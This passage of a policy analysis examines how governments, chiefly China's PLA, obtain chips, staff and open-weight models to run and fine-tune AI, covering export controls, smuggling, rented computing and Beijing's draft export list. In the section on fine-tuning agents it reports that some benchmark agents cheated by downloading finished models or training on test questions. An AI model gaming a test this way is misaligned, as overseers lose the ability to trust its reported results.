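In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began considering applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion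 in sales* (2026) lists conditions including testing by an outside laboratory in the United States, a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country, and a limit on shipments to China of half the quantity sold to American customers. Buyers also had to show that they would not use the chips for military purposes.

By May 2026, American officials had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each on these terms, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Licensing data released by a House committee shows approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026.

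The Chinese government then held back most of the H200s. It wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and reportedly worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through American territory. By November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet allowed into the mainland, though several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, and Kress did not explain the decision. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before this. At the start of December an American licence for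 H200 sales was still possible, but Nvidia was not shipping the chips and Beijing was letting few in.

### Smuggling and location checks

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to the country. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, more than 3,000 times as many as the PLA laboratory requested.

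Huang has since changed his position. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that a congressman who questioned him behind closed doors on 1 December said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted, without specifying Nvidia's. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that two days later, at a Senate hearing, he accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's restricted chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold chips to customers it expected to divert them.

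A manufacturer can try to detect smuggling by checking where its chips are. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. If a chip registered in Malaysia never replies that quickly to a server near its registered location, someone may have moved it.

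Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that can show which country a chip is in, but it made the software optional and opposed a bill to require location checks. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Congress may still make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which supporters hope to attach to the annual defence bill.

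These checks would work best against large cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A chip on one of the PLA's isolated networks could not reply to a message. The lack of a reply might alert Nvidia that the chip was missing, but would not reveal where it was or stop it from running a model. A location check also would not show who was using a chip, so a chip in Singapore would pass even if a company in Beijing was renting it.

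### Rented computing

After the 2023 rules, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

BIS restricted this practice on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators cannot avoid the limit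 by dividing the work among linked data centres, and it also applies if they start serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

For someone who only wants to run a model, 750 chips are a lot. They would fill 93 servers, and if the chips were H200s, each server could hold its own copy of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. They would also be enough to train some models. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model behind R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 chips would provide in about five months. But V3 dates from December 2024, and a developer trying to keep up with the newest models would need far more computing, including for failed experiments.

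The new rule may also be open to challenge. BIS says its 2023 rule already covered renting. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it was not sure it already had it.

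Renting chips abroad is of little use to a PLA unit that has to run its model on an isolated network. A Chinese cloud company could be more useful because it could serve the unit from inside China with legally imported H200s. That would break the ban on military use, but Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, expects the checks on these companies' customers to be hard to enforce (The News International, *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*).

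The November rule also formally ended a control on exporting certain model weights, which the Biden administration had written but no one had ever enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists this among the main changes. American export policy on AI now concentrates on hardware, which is more practical to control because servers have to be physically shipped, while model weights can be sent online.

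### Huawei chips in military contracts

The PLA can also buy Chinese chips. Cheung and Lau found that one of the largest military contracts connected with DeepSeek went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province that builds its servers mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Much of its revenue appears to come from contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, to supply AI hardware to the PLA and other defence buyers. The company advertises its use of domestic components.

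Chinese chips can run the models the PLA has asked for. The widely used Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory. Three can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Eleven can hold R1 at one byte per parameter, so two eight-chip servers would hold it with memory left for conversations. A unit may need more chips, electricity and time to get the software working than it would with Nvidia, but an army can accept that for an important system.

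PLA researchers claim that DeepSeek allows advanced reasoning on Huawei's Kirin processors as well as on Ascends. Huawei designed Kirin processors for phones, which have far less memory than R1 needs. The claim can be true only of much smaller models, such as R1's distilled versions.

Making enough chips is a bigger problem for Huawei than the performance of each one. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor. In December 2024 the United States added export controls on this memory. Squire Patton Boggs describes the rules as meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. The United States also restricts exports of chipmaking machines, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that this was crucial to keeping the American lead. If Huawei cannot get enough memory or make enough processors, the PLA,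 internet companies and AI developers have to compete for the Ascend chips it does produce.

### One installation, a national service and the next model

Export controls do little to prevent a single installation in China. A unit that wants to run a private copy of a trillion-parameter model needs one H200 server or a few Ascend servers, and smugglers have allegedly moved thousands of American servers. The controls would have to work almost perfectly to keep a well-funded laboratory from getting sixteen chips. They can still raise the price, cause delays and leave the unit without the manufacturer's support.

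Serving a whole army or civil service would take many more chips. If a Chinese version of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, also had 1.3 million users, 5% of them were using it at any moment, and one server could handle 100 people at once, it would need 650 eight-chip servers, or 5,200 chips. The true number could be several times higher or lower, and much higher if each user left AI agents working all day.

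China could find 5,200 chips, since individual internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s. But it would have to divert them from other uses, and a shortage might lead officials to reserve the largest model for a few headquarters and give everyone else a smaller one. At this scale, export controls therefore affect how many people can use the best models and how long they wait for answers.

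Export controls affect training most. The many thousands of chips that train a leading model have to exchange data constantly, so a developer cannot easily rely on small batches smuggled to different places. Khan estimated that the January rule could let about two million chips like the H200 into China, which would provide as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company has. Withholding those chips could slow Chinese developers considerably. The PLA would be affected later, when the next DeepSeek or Qwen model arrived late or turned out weaker.

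### CSET's case and Nvidia's reply

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA benefits from American chips both by buying some directly and by using models that Chinese companies trained on them, so slowing those companies would also slow the PLA. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 9,000 PLA requests published in 2023 and 2024. But it left out most requests for semiconductors, so McFaul and Bresnick's later article is better evidence about hardware.

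Huang has replied that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. The tenders show that some units wanted American chips anyway, but not how many units got them, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use. Many of the tenders they read required domestic technology, which fits Huang's account. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that in his answers on 1 December, Huang did not repeat his earlier assurance that China was not using American chips to train its weapons.

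His claim about need is more convincing for running models than for training them. A military that can run its own copies of models on Ascend chips does not have to buy from Nvidia. But if it depends on DeepSeek for new models, and DeepSeek depends on Nvidia, it still benefits from American chips without owning any. This indirect benefit is the stronger part of CSET's case, but that part will weaken if Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, as Zhipu reportedly already does with Huawei's.

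Huang also argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American technology. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, a market he has put at $50 billion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes the sales and also has an interest, since his company competes with Chinese developers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both men's positions.

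The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong complicate Huang's argument. The United States offered to sell H200s to China, but Beijing chose to go short of them to protect its own chipmakers. It evidently understands the risk of dependence as well as Huang does. The chips also complicate the case for export controls, because for most of 2026 Beijing was keeping H200s from Chinese developers. American controls mattered more for Nvidia's newer chips, which the company could not legally sell to China at all.

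### States with no chips of their own

Smaller countries have no chipmaker of their own comparable to Huawei. The United States has arms embargoes on 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and the smaller ones face the same kinds of restriction as China with much less money and industry. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mainly to stop chips from being passed on to China. Holland & Knight's summary also lists the United Arab Emirates. Governments in these countries may have to wait for American approval before buying large numbers of chips. Other governments may be able to buy a server much as a company would.

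Even an embargoed state has options for a single installation. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards, which are sold worldwide. R1 can run slowly from a server's ordinary memory. The state could also buy Huawei's Ascend chips, if any were available, or smuggle in a few Nvidia servers. It could rent computing abroad below the new threshold, but the data centre's owner could cut it off, so the state would lose much of the independence that self-hosting was meant to provide.

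Export controls can limit a state much more severely when it wants to offer a large model to every ministry. A few thousand smuggled chips would be hard to hide and even harder to pay for. Most small states would be unable to train a competitive model of their own even without controls.

Chips, like weights, keep working after the supplier stops selling, but they eventually fail, and newer models may be too large for them. A state with one server of eight H100s could run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. A two-trillion-parameter model would not fit on that server even at 4 bits, so the state would have to find more chips or keep using the older model.

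## The people needed to adapt and run the models

A government with a model's weights and a server to run them on still needs people to turn them into a working system. One technician may be enough to get a small model answering questions, while training a leading model from scratch takes a large laboratory. Most of what armies and police forces want requires a staff between those two sizes, and they can hire outsiders to do much of the work.

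### Running a model and connecting it to documents

Installing a downloaded model is a job for a systems administrator. For a small model, a free program such as Ollama automates most of the installation. The largest models are harder, because someone has to split the weights across several chips and keep the system stable when many people use it at once. One or two people can still manage this, so the main cost is the server. *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives a price of 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan (about $180,000 to $210,000) for a server with Nvidia's H20 chips, sold ready to run DeepSeek.

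The US Army was running downloaded models before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022, analysts at its Research and Analysis Center used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to sort and summarise documents on classified networks during a large experiment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 often did well but struggled with Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment.

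A newly installed model has no information about an agency's own files. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, which does not change the model's weights. A program cuts the documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When an officer asks a question, the program finds the passages that match it most closely and gives them to the model along with the question.

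One programmer can build a demonstration of this in days with free software. A dependable system takes longer, because the files often include poor scans, orders that have since been replaced, and documents too sensitive for every user to see. Only people who know the files can sort these problems out. Zhao reports that Chinese hospitals had trouble because their departments kept data separately and much of it was of poor quality. The choice of model matters too. According to one of Zhao's sources, a 70-billion-parameter model could manage a small retrieval demonstration but struggled to run it smoothly.

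### Two analysts and 4,300 Army documents

Ruiz and Sell then fine-tuned three models for the Army over several months, mostly on computers at the Naval Postgraduate School. The paper lists no one else as an author, though others may have helped. They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents, about 80 million tokens, as training material.

Their first two attempts fell short. They had assumed the text would need little cleaning, but for the second version they removed contents pages and lists of references. They also switched to Llama 2 and added about 52,000 general questions and answers. This model followed instructions but handled follow-up questions badly. For the third version, they had a larger open-weight model turn the Army documents into about 500,000 questions and answers and check the quality of each. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these and about 300,000 general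 ones.

The final training run took 26 hours on four of Nvidia's A100 chips, or nearly 72 hours including the time to generate the questions. Even if all four chips were busy throughout, the total would be only 288 chip-hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting a faster H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the computing for the third version was probably worth less than $900. The analysts' time cost far more. If each cost the Army $10,000 a month, half a year's work by both would come to $120,000.

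The second version may also have broken Meta's ban on military use, because Ruiz and Sell published their paper in October 2024, a month before Meta exempted American defence agencies. Meta may have given the Army permission privately, but the paper suggests that American military researchers were using Llama much as the ChatBIT team was.

### Testing and building a system

Ruiz and Sell judged their first two models by reading answers to a fixed set of questions. They then wrote MilBench, a program that scores a model's knowledge of the Army with tasks based on doctrine and existing assessments. A program like this can score thousands of responses overnight, but someone who knows the subject has to supply the correct answers.

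Testing can take more staff time than fine-tuning. Catching a rare fault can take about 300 scenarios. If an officer needs ten minutes to write each one and mark the answer, that is 50 hours of work. The officer can reuse the scenarios for the next model but must still mark the new answers. The best person for this work may be an experienced targeting officer or detective, whose commander will also need them for other work.

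An agency that builds a model into a command or police system also needs software engineers, security staff and people to train users. The engineers have to connect the model to maps, radios or case files and decide what happens when it fails. Integration takes many more people than fine-tuning, though most of them need no special knowledge of AI. It can take months even when the platform already exists, as the Pentagon's seven-month effort to replace Claude shows.

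### A chatbot for Unit 8200

An Israeli project shows where the needed skills become scarce. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to adapt the technology for intelligence work. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that OpenAI rejected a request from Unit 8200, an elite cyber and surveillance unit, for direct access to its model and would not let the unit install it on an offline system. Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, not the dialects Palestinians speak on the phone.

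The team made little progress at first. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, the unit recruited reservists who had worked on language models at companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Employees of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, also worked on the project during their reserve duty. According to one source, the unit trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether it had been put into use.

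Few transcripts of spoken Arabic exist online, so money alone could not solve the problem of dialect. Unit 8200 had the recordings but lacked people who could train a model on so much data. People doing this work have to spread it across many chips, restart it when a chip fails, and mix in enough general text to preserve the model's earlier abilities. The project's leader did not say whether the unit started from an existing model.

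The computing may have been the easy part. At three-quarters of a word per token, a typical figure for English, 100 billion words come to about 133 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and token, so for a model with 70 billion parameters the total is

6 × 70 billion × 133 billion ≈ 5.6 × 10²² calculations

An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 39,000 hours for this, at a cost of around $117,000 at $3 an hour. Unit 8200's model may be larger or smaller, and Arabic often needs more tokens than English, but an intelligence agency could afford several times that.

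### The steepest rise

Training a competitive model from scratch takes far more data, computing and staff. The 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3 would cost $7 million to $8.4 million at the same rental prices, not counting failed experiments or salaries. Meta's paper on Llama 1 has 14 authors, and its paper on Llama 2 has 68.

The team sizes in the table are rough estimates, except the one for fine-tuning, which comes from the Army project. Pay is calculated at $10,000 per person per month, which is too high for many countries and too low for leading AI researchers.

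| Task | Main skills | Rough team | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a downloaded model | Systems administration | 1–2 people for a few weeks | $28,000–$210,000 for a ready-made server |
| Connecting it to documents | Programming, knowledge of the files | 2–5 people for three months | $60,000–$150,000 in pay |
| Fine-tuning | Machine learning, preparing data | 2 people for six months | $120,000 in pay, under $1,000 in computing for the final version |
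| Testing | Police or military experience, statistics | 2–5 people for a month per version | $20,000–$50,000 in pay |
| Building it into a command or police system | Software engineering, security, training users | 20–50 people for a year | $2.4–$6 million in pay |
| Continued large-scale training | Experience of training on many chips | 10–30 people for six months | $0.6–$1.8 million in pay, about $117,000 in computing for one run |
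| Training from scratch | The above, plus research and collecting data | Dozens to hundreds of people | Over $7 million in computing, up to hundreds of millions of dollars in total for a leading model |

An agency needs many more people to build a full command or police system, but banks and telephone companies employ similar engineers. The need for rare skills rises most with continued large-scale training. The third Army model took 104 chip-hours to train, while even the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 took 135,000, about 1,300 times as many. Few people have led a training run that large, because only a few organisations can pay for one. A government that downloads a finished model doesn't need people with that experience.

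### Thousands of bidders

China's armed forces (the PLA) hire companies and universities for much of this work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more.

Nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were "nontraditional vendors", meaning they did not report state ownership. Some may have undisclosed state ties. Two-thirds of these vendors started after 2010, and together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or institutes with defence ties, including NORINCO. The newer companies have widened the PLA's choice of suppliers without replacing the old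 ones.

Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is slightly more than the price of one H20 server. The data also covers drones, robots and virtual reality, so it doesn't show how many of the companies could adapt a language model, and it ends just before DeepSeek released R1. Cheung and Lau suggest that private companies may have won most of the later DeepSeek contracts because they respond to new technology faster than state-owned ones.

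DataExa, a company in Xiamen, sells the PLA a nearly complete AI package. It launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023, according to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a China: Technosphere newsletter article based largely on the company's own material. Customers can choose a version with 7, 14, 72 or at least 130 billion parameters, combine it with DeepSeek, and buy a server with the model preinstalled. In March 2026 DataExa added MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw.

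Tianji's sizes suggest that DataExa did not train it from scratch. Alibaba's first Qwen models also came in versions with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and Zhipu helped release a 130-billion-parameter model, GLM-130B, in 2022. If Tianji is built on these models, a PLA unit could be using Qwen or GLM even if no tender mentions them and the unit employs nobody who can fine-tune a model.

DataExa lists most branches of the PLA as customers. It says that one command uses Tianji to plan ammunition transport and that a joint operations centre has cut to eight seconds the time it takes to assess a threat, assign a target and assess the damage. A weapon often takes longer than that to reach its target, so the figure must come from a simulation or leave out the attack itself. A seller has good reason not to explain this, so a customer needs at least one person on its own staff who knows to ask.

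### Ready-made servers that stood idle

Local governments in China can buy a simpler package called an all-in-one machine, a server with DeepSeek already installed. South China Morning Post (2025) reported in March 2025 that dozens of Chinese manufacturers, including Lenovo and Huawei, were selling them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, says the machines spare buyers from choosing hardware, checking that the parts are compatible and setting up the software. By March 2025, at least 72 local governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025).

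By July the boom was fading. Sellers told Zhao that almost no customers had bought again. Only one leading vendor had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. A dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines in the first half of the year knew of one that was really in use, at a foreign trade company with hundreds of shops. The company had installed its own model to answer customers, so that one employee could look after four or five shops instead of one or two. It expected to recover its costs the following year.

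Many of the other buyers had cared more about owning a machine than using it. Even leading manufacturers sold supporting software with only 10 to 20% of their machines. One state-owned company in Guangdong, which apparently had nobody who knew what to ask for, issued a document of nearly 30 pages to buy a DeepSeek machine for 400,000 yuan (about $56,000). Its list of requirements was six lines long and did not mention the type of chip.

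Huanqiu's *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, an article by a Chinese research institute, describes similar waste. It says some local governments spent heavily on DeepSeek and computing equipment without assessing their needs, then did not get the results they expected. Some were copying one another. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translated Zhao's report, concludes in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* that adoption has been much slower than the announcements implied. He blames exaggerated publicity, the difficulty of using local data, and buyers who gave little thought to whether the machines would be worth the money.

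Zhao's sources were mostly sellers, some under false names, and falling sales may have made them unusually gloomy. The report is from 2025, and none of the idle machines it describes belonged to a police force or the PLA. But it is consistent with the work involved. An all-in-one machine handles the systems administrator's work, but the buyer must still connect it to documents, test it and persuade staff to use it. Suppliers had to visit customers to add their data and fix problems, and one salesman needed a week or two to test that a new machine was reliable, even after he had learned to do it faster.

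The central government has since tried to limit the waste. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the country's main planning agency, warn against "redundant or ineffective construction" and tell county governments that in principle they should use the models and computers of higher levels of government instead of building their own. Departments may still train their own models for specialised work such as helping law enforcement. Mainland China has more than 2,800 counties and similar districts but only 31 provincial-level governments, so a province that follows the guidelines could serve dozens of counties with one capable team.

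### AI agents that fine-tune models

AI agents can now do some of the fine-tuning themselves. Rank and colleagues gave agents a small base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on a test. The agents had to find their own data and write the training programs.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Google model to write short programs. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time when it was 38% complete. The agent cut this to 20,000 examples, found a missing file that was preventing the test from running, and trained the model again with 30,000. After nine hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from zero to 37.3%. The agent cost $4.62 to use, and the chip cost at most about $30.

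The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across seven tests. The developers' own finished versions of the same models averaged 51.1%, and the base models reached 18.1% without any training when the researchers showed them a few worked examples. The agents did much better on some narrow tasks. One trained the Google model to choose the right software command for a request, and the model scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Sorting posts for a censor is also a narrow task, and it is easy to score if human censors have already labelled enough examples.

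The agents' job was harder than a ministry's would be because the rules required them to start from base models. Some cheated by downloading finished models, which a ministry could sensibly do. Others cheated by training on the test questions. A ministry that trusted such an agent's score could deploy a model that had learned little beyond the test, so it would need someone to keep a separate set of questions hidden from the agent.

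Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 runs from this benchmark. They call the agents reliable at carrying out training, though only 900 of the runs started any. The agents were good at fixing errors and adjusting settings, but they changed strategy between consecutive training attempts only 2.1% of the time, even when the results were poor.

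Lim and colleagues gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its work. With these, it closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and its developer's finished version, compared with 48.6% when it worked alone. *AutoTrainess* (2026) also found that agents did better with human know-how written as reusable instructions. But Lim and colleagues' agent accepted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. When a person told the agent once during a run to switch strategy, the final score was up to 17.44 points higher than when the agent continued by itself.

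An agency that wants to fine-tune a small model for a narrow task may therefore need only one experienced person to check on several AI agents, instead of a small team. The experiments provide no evidence that agents can fine-tune the largest models this well. The agents also did not have to decide what a police force should measure, get access to its files or convince officers to use the result. Agents can help write the software for a larger system, but experts still need to test it.

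The developer of a closed model could refuse to let its agent work on a surveillance tool. But the open-weight GLM-5.2 closed 47.1% of the gap in Lim and colleagues' tests, almost as much as Opus 4.6 did alone. Newer open-weight models may be better. In March 2026, GLM-5 had the highest average of the open-weight models in Rank and colleagues' comparison, at 13.9%. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) lists 36.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August, and LLM Stats gives 37.1% for MiniMax M3. The MiniMax score is self-reported, and the tests may have differed. Still, a government with enough chips can now self-host both the agent and the model the agent is training.

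### Engineers and contractors who refuse

Once a government has the weights, the people it asks to adapt them can still refuse. Their refusal can have more effect than the original developer's objection, because the work cannot go ahead until the government finds someone else to do it. How long that takes depends on how many others have the skill.

In China the delay would usually be short. Of the organisations that bid for the PLA contracts McFaul and colleagues studied, about 2,200 won none, so a company that withdrew would probably have several rivals ready to take its place. Companies have a reason to bid even for small sums, because the contracts can lead to further military work that isn't open to competition. An individual engineer who fine-tunes models or connects them to documents is even easier to replace. The records cover only bids and awards, so they can't show how many companies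 stayed away because they objected to the work.

A company's refusal would matter more if it had a rare combination of skills and permissions. 100 Trust, for example, builds servers around Chinese chips and is eligible for classified projects. If it withdrew, a state-owned supplier could probably take over, but might be slower. The researchers who train the next DeepSeek or Qwen would be much harder to replace, though a unit adapting an existing model does not need them.

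Israel is small but has an unusually large supply of AI specialists, many of whom it can call up as reservists. OpenAI's refusal left Unit 8200 without a model it could run offline, and a shortage of skilled people prolonged the problem for months. The war then brought in experts from other companies. Google said its employees' work in the reserves was not connected to the company, so an employer's policy on military work might not have kept its staff out of the project. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, but this did not give it an offline copy.

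Most small states have fewer specialists and no similar way to bring them in from leading companies. Suppose an interior ministry has three engineers who can fine-tune and test a model. If two refuse or move abroad, the project may stop. The ministry could threaten its engineers, but it would have trouble proving that they were working badly on purpose. Even Ruiz and Sell, who wanted their project to succeed, needed three attempts to get a model they were happy with.

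The Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen shows that developers outside the leading AI countries can fine-tune a model, so this skill may not be scarce for long. AI agents should help small states more than they help China, because China already has plenty of people to do the work. Finding people to test and build a full police system will remain harder.

A small state can also hire a foreign contractor, but that gives the contractor and its government the power to refuse. The contractor could stop repairing the system or refuse to install a newer model. The United States could also threaten the contractor with sanctions. It had not sanctioned most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in McFaul and colleagues' data. A Chinese company that sells only to the PLA may not care about sanctions, but one that wants customers in several countries has more to lose. To reduce this dependence,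 the ministry can have the contractor train ministry staff, if they stay long enough to install the next model.

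## What happens if new open-weight releases stop

A government that can install new models itself still depends on someone publishing them. A developer cannot recall weights it has already released, but it can keep its next model closed. The old model still works as before, but its users fall further behind each time a better closed model comes out. An office that only translates documents may never mind. Falling behind matters most to users who have to keep up with a rival and cannot download an equally good model from someone else.

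### Who still publishes weights

By late 2026 some of the best-known developers had become more selective, while others were still publishing their leading models:

| Developer | Recent practice |
|---|---|
| Meta | Published Llama, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August |
| Alibaba | Published many Qwen models, but announced its latest flagship without weights |
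| DeepSeek | Publishes its main models, including V4 Pro |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November |
| Zhipu | Published GLM-5.3 in August |
| Mistral | Publishes some models and keeps others closed |
| OpenAI | Published two gpt-oss models, keeps its strongest models closed |
| Nvidia | Publishes the Nemotron family |

Axios reported the launch of Muse Spark, and the Hindustan Times reported the launch of Muse Glimmer. Meta's change came too late to affect the Chinese projects built on Llama, because their developers already had the weights.

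Alibaba's change could matter more because so many people build on Qwen. Ding and Anderson reported in November that users could not download the full version of Alibaba's new flagship (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Alibaba may still publish it later. Moonshot, for example, published the weights for Kimi K3 11 days after announcing the model on 16 July, according to HaystackID's *doordash ai inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*.

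A developer can also publish its next model with one ability reduced. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same with Hy4. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. An army that downloads a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro gets better translation and planning, but less help with hacking than the developer could have provided. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though not perfect.

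### Beijing's draft export list

Moonshot and Tencent released their weakened models soon after the Chinese government proposed new export controls. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, a developer would need a licence to export the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

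Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need a licence under the second test. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from 2025, would not have needed one under the first two. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, puts it at 1 trillion parameters and 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. But developers are moving past these limits. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

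According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Akin lists such data as a separate reason for requiring a licence, as does the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The rules would cover more models under the law firms' reading.

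The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release. This clearly protects models that are already out, but new ones are less certain, because a developer might need permission to release them. The Commerce Ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source technology, which would be unnecessary if every open release were exempt. An automatic licence would be a small burden on developers, but once the procedure existed, the government could make it stricter.

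The public could comment until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. A registration requirement took effect immediately, so companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example. Registering does not involve asking for permission, though, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

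If Beijing stopped new releases, foreign governments could still use the models online. The ministry says that access through an app or a programming interface would fall outside the controls, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. A foreign interior ministry would then have to send its posts to a Chinese developer, which could read them and close the account. The controls would not stop developers from supplying the PLA, because supplying a model inside China is not an export.

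Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Moonshot's release supports the first claim. The second depends on how the ministry treats new releases in the final rules.

### Washington's support for open weights

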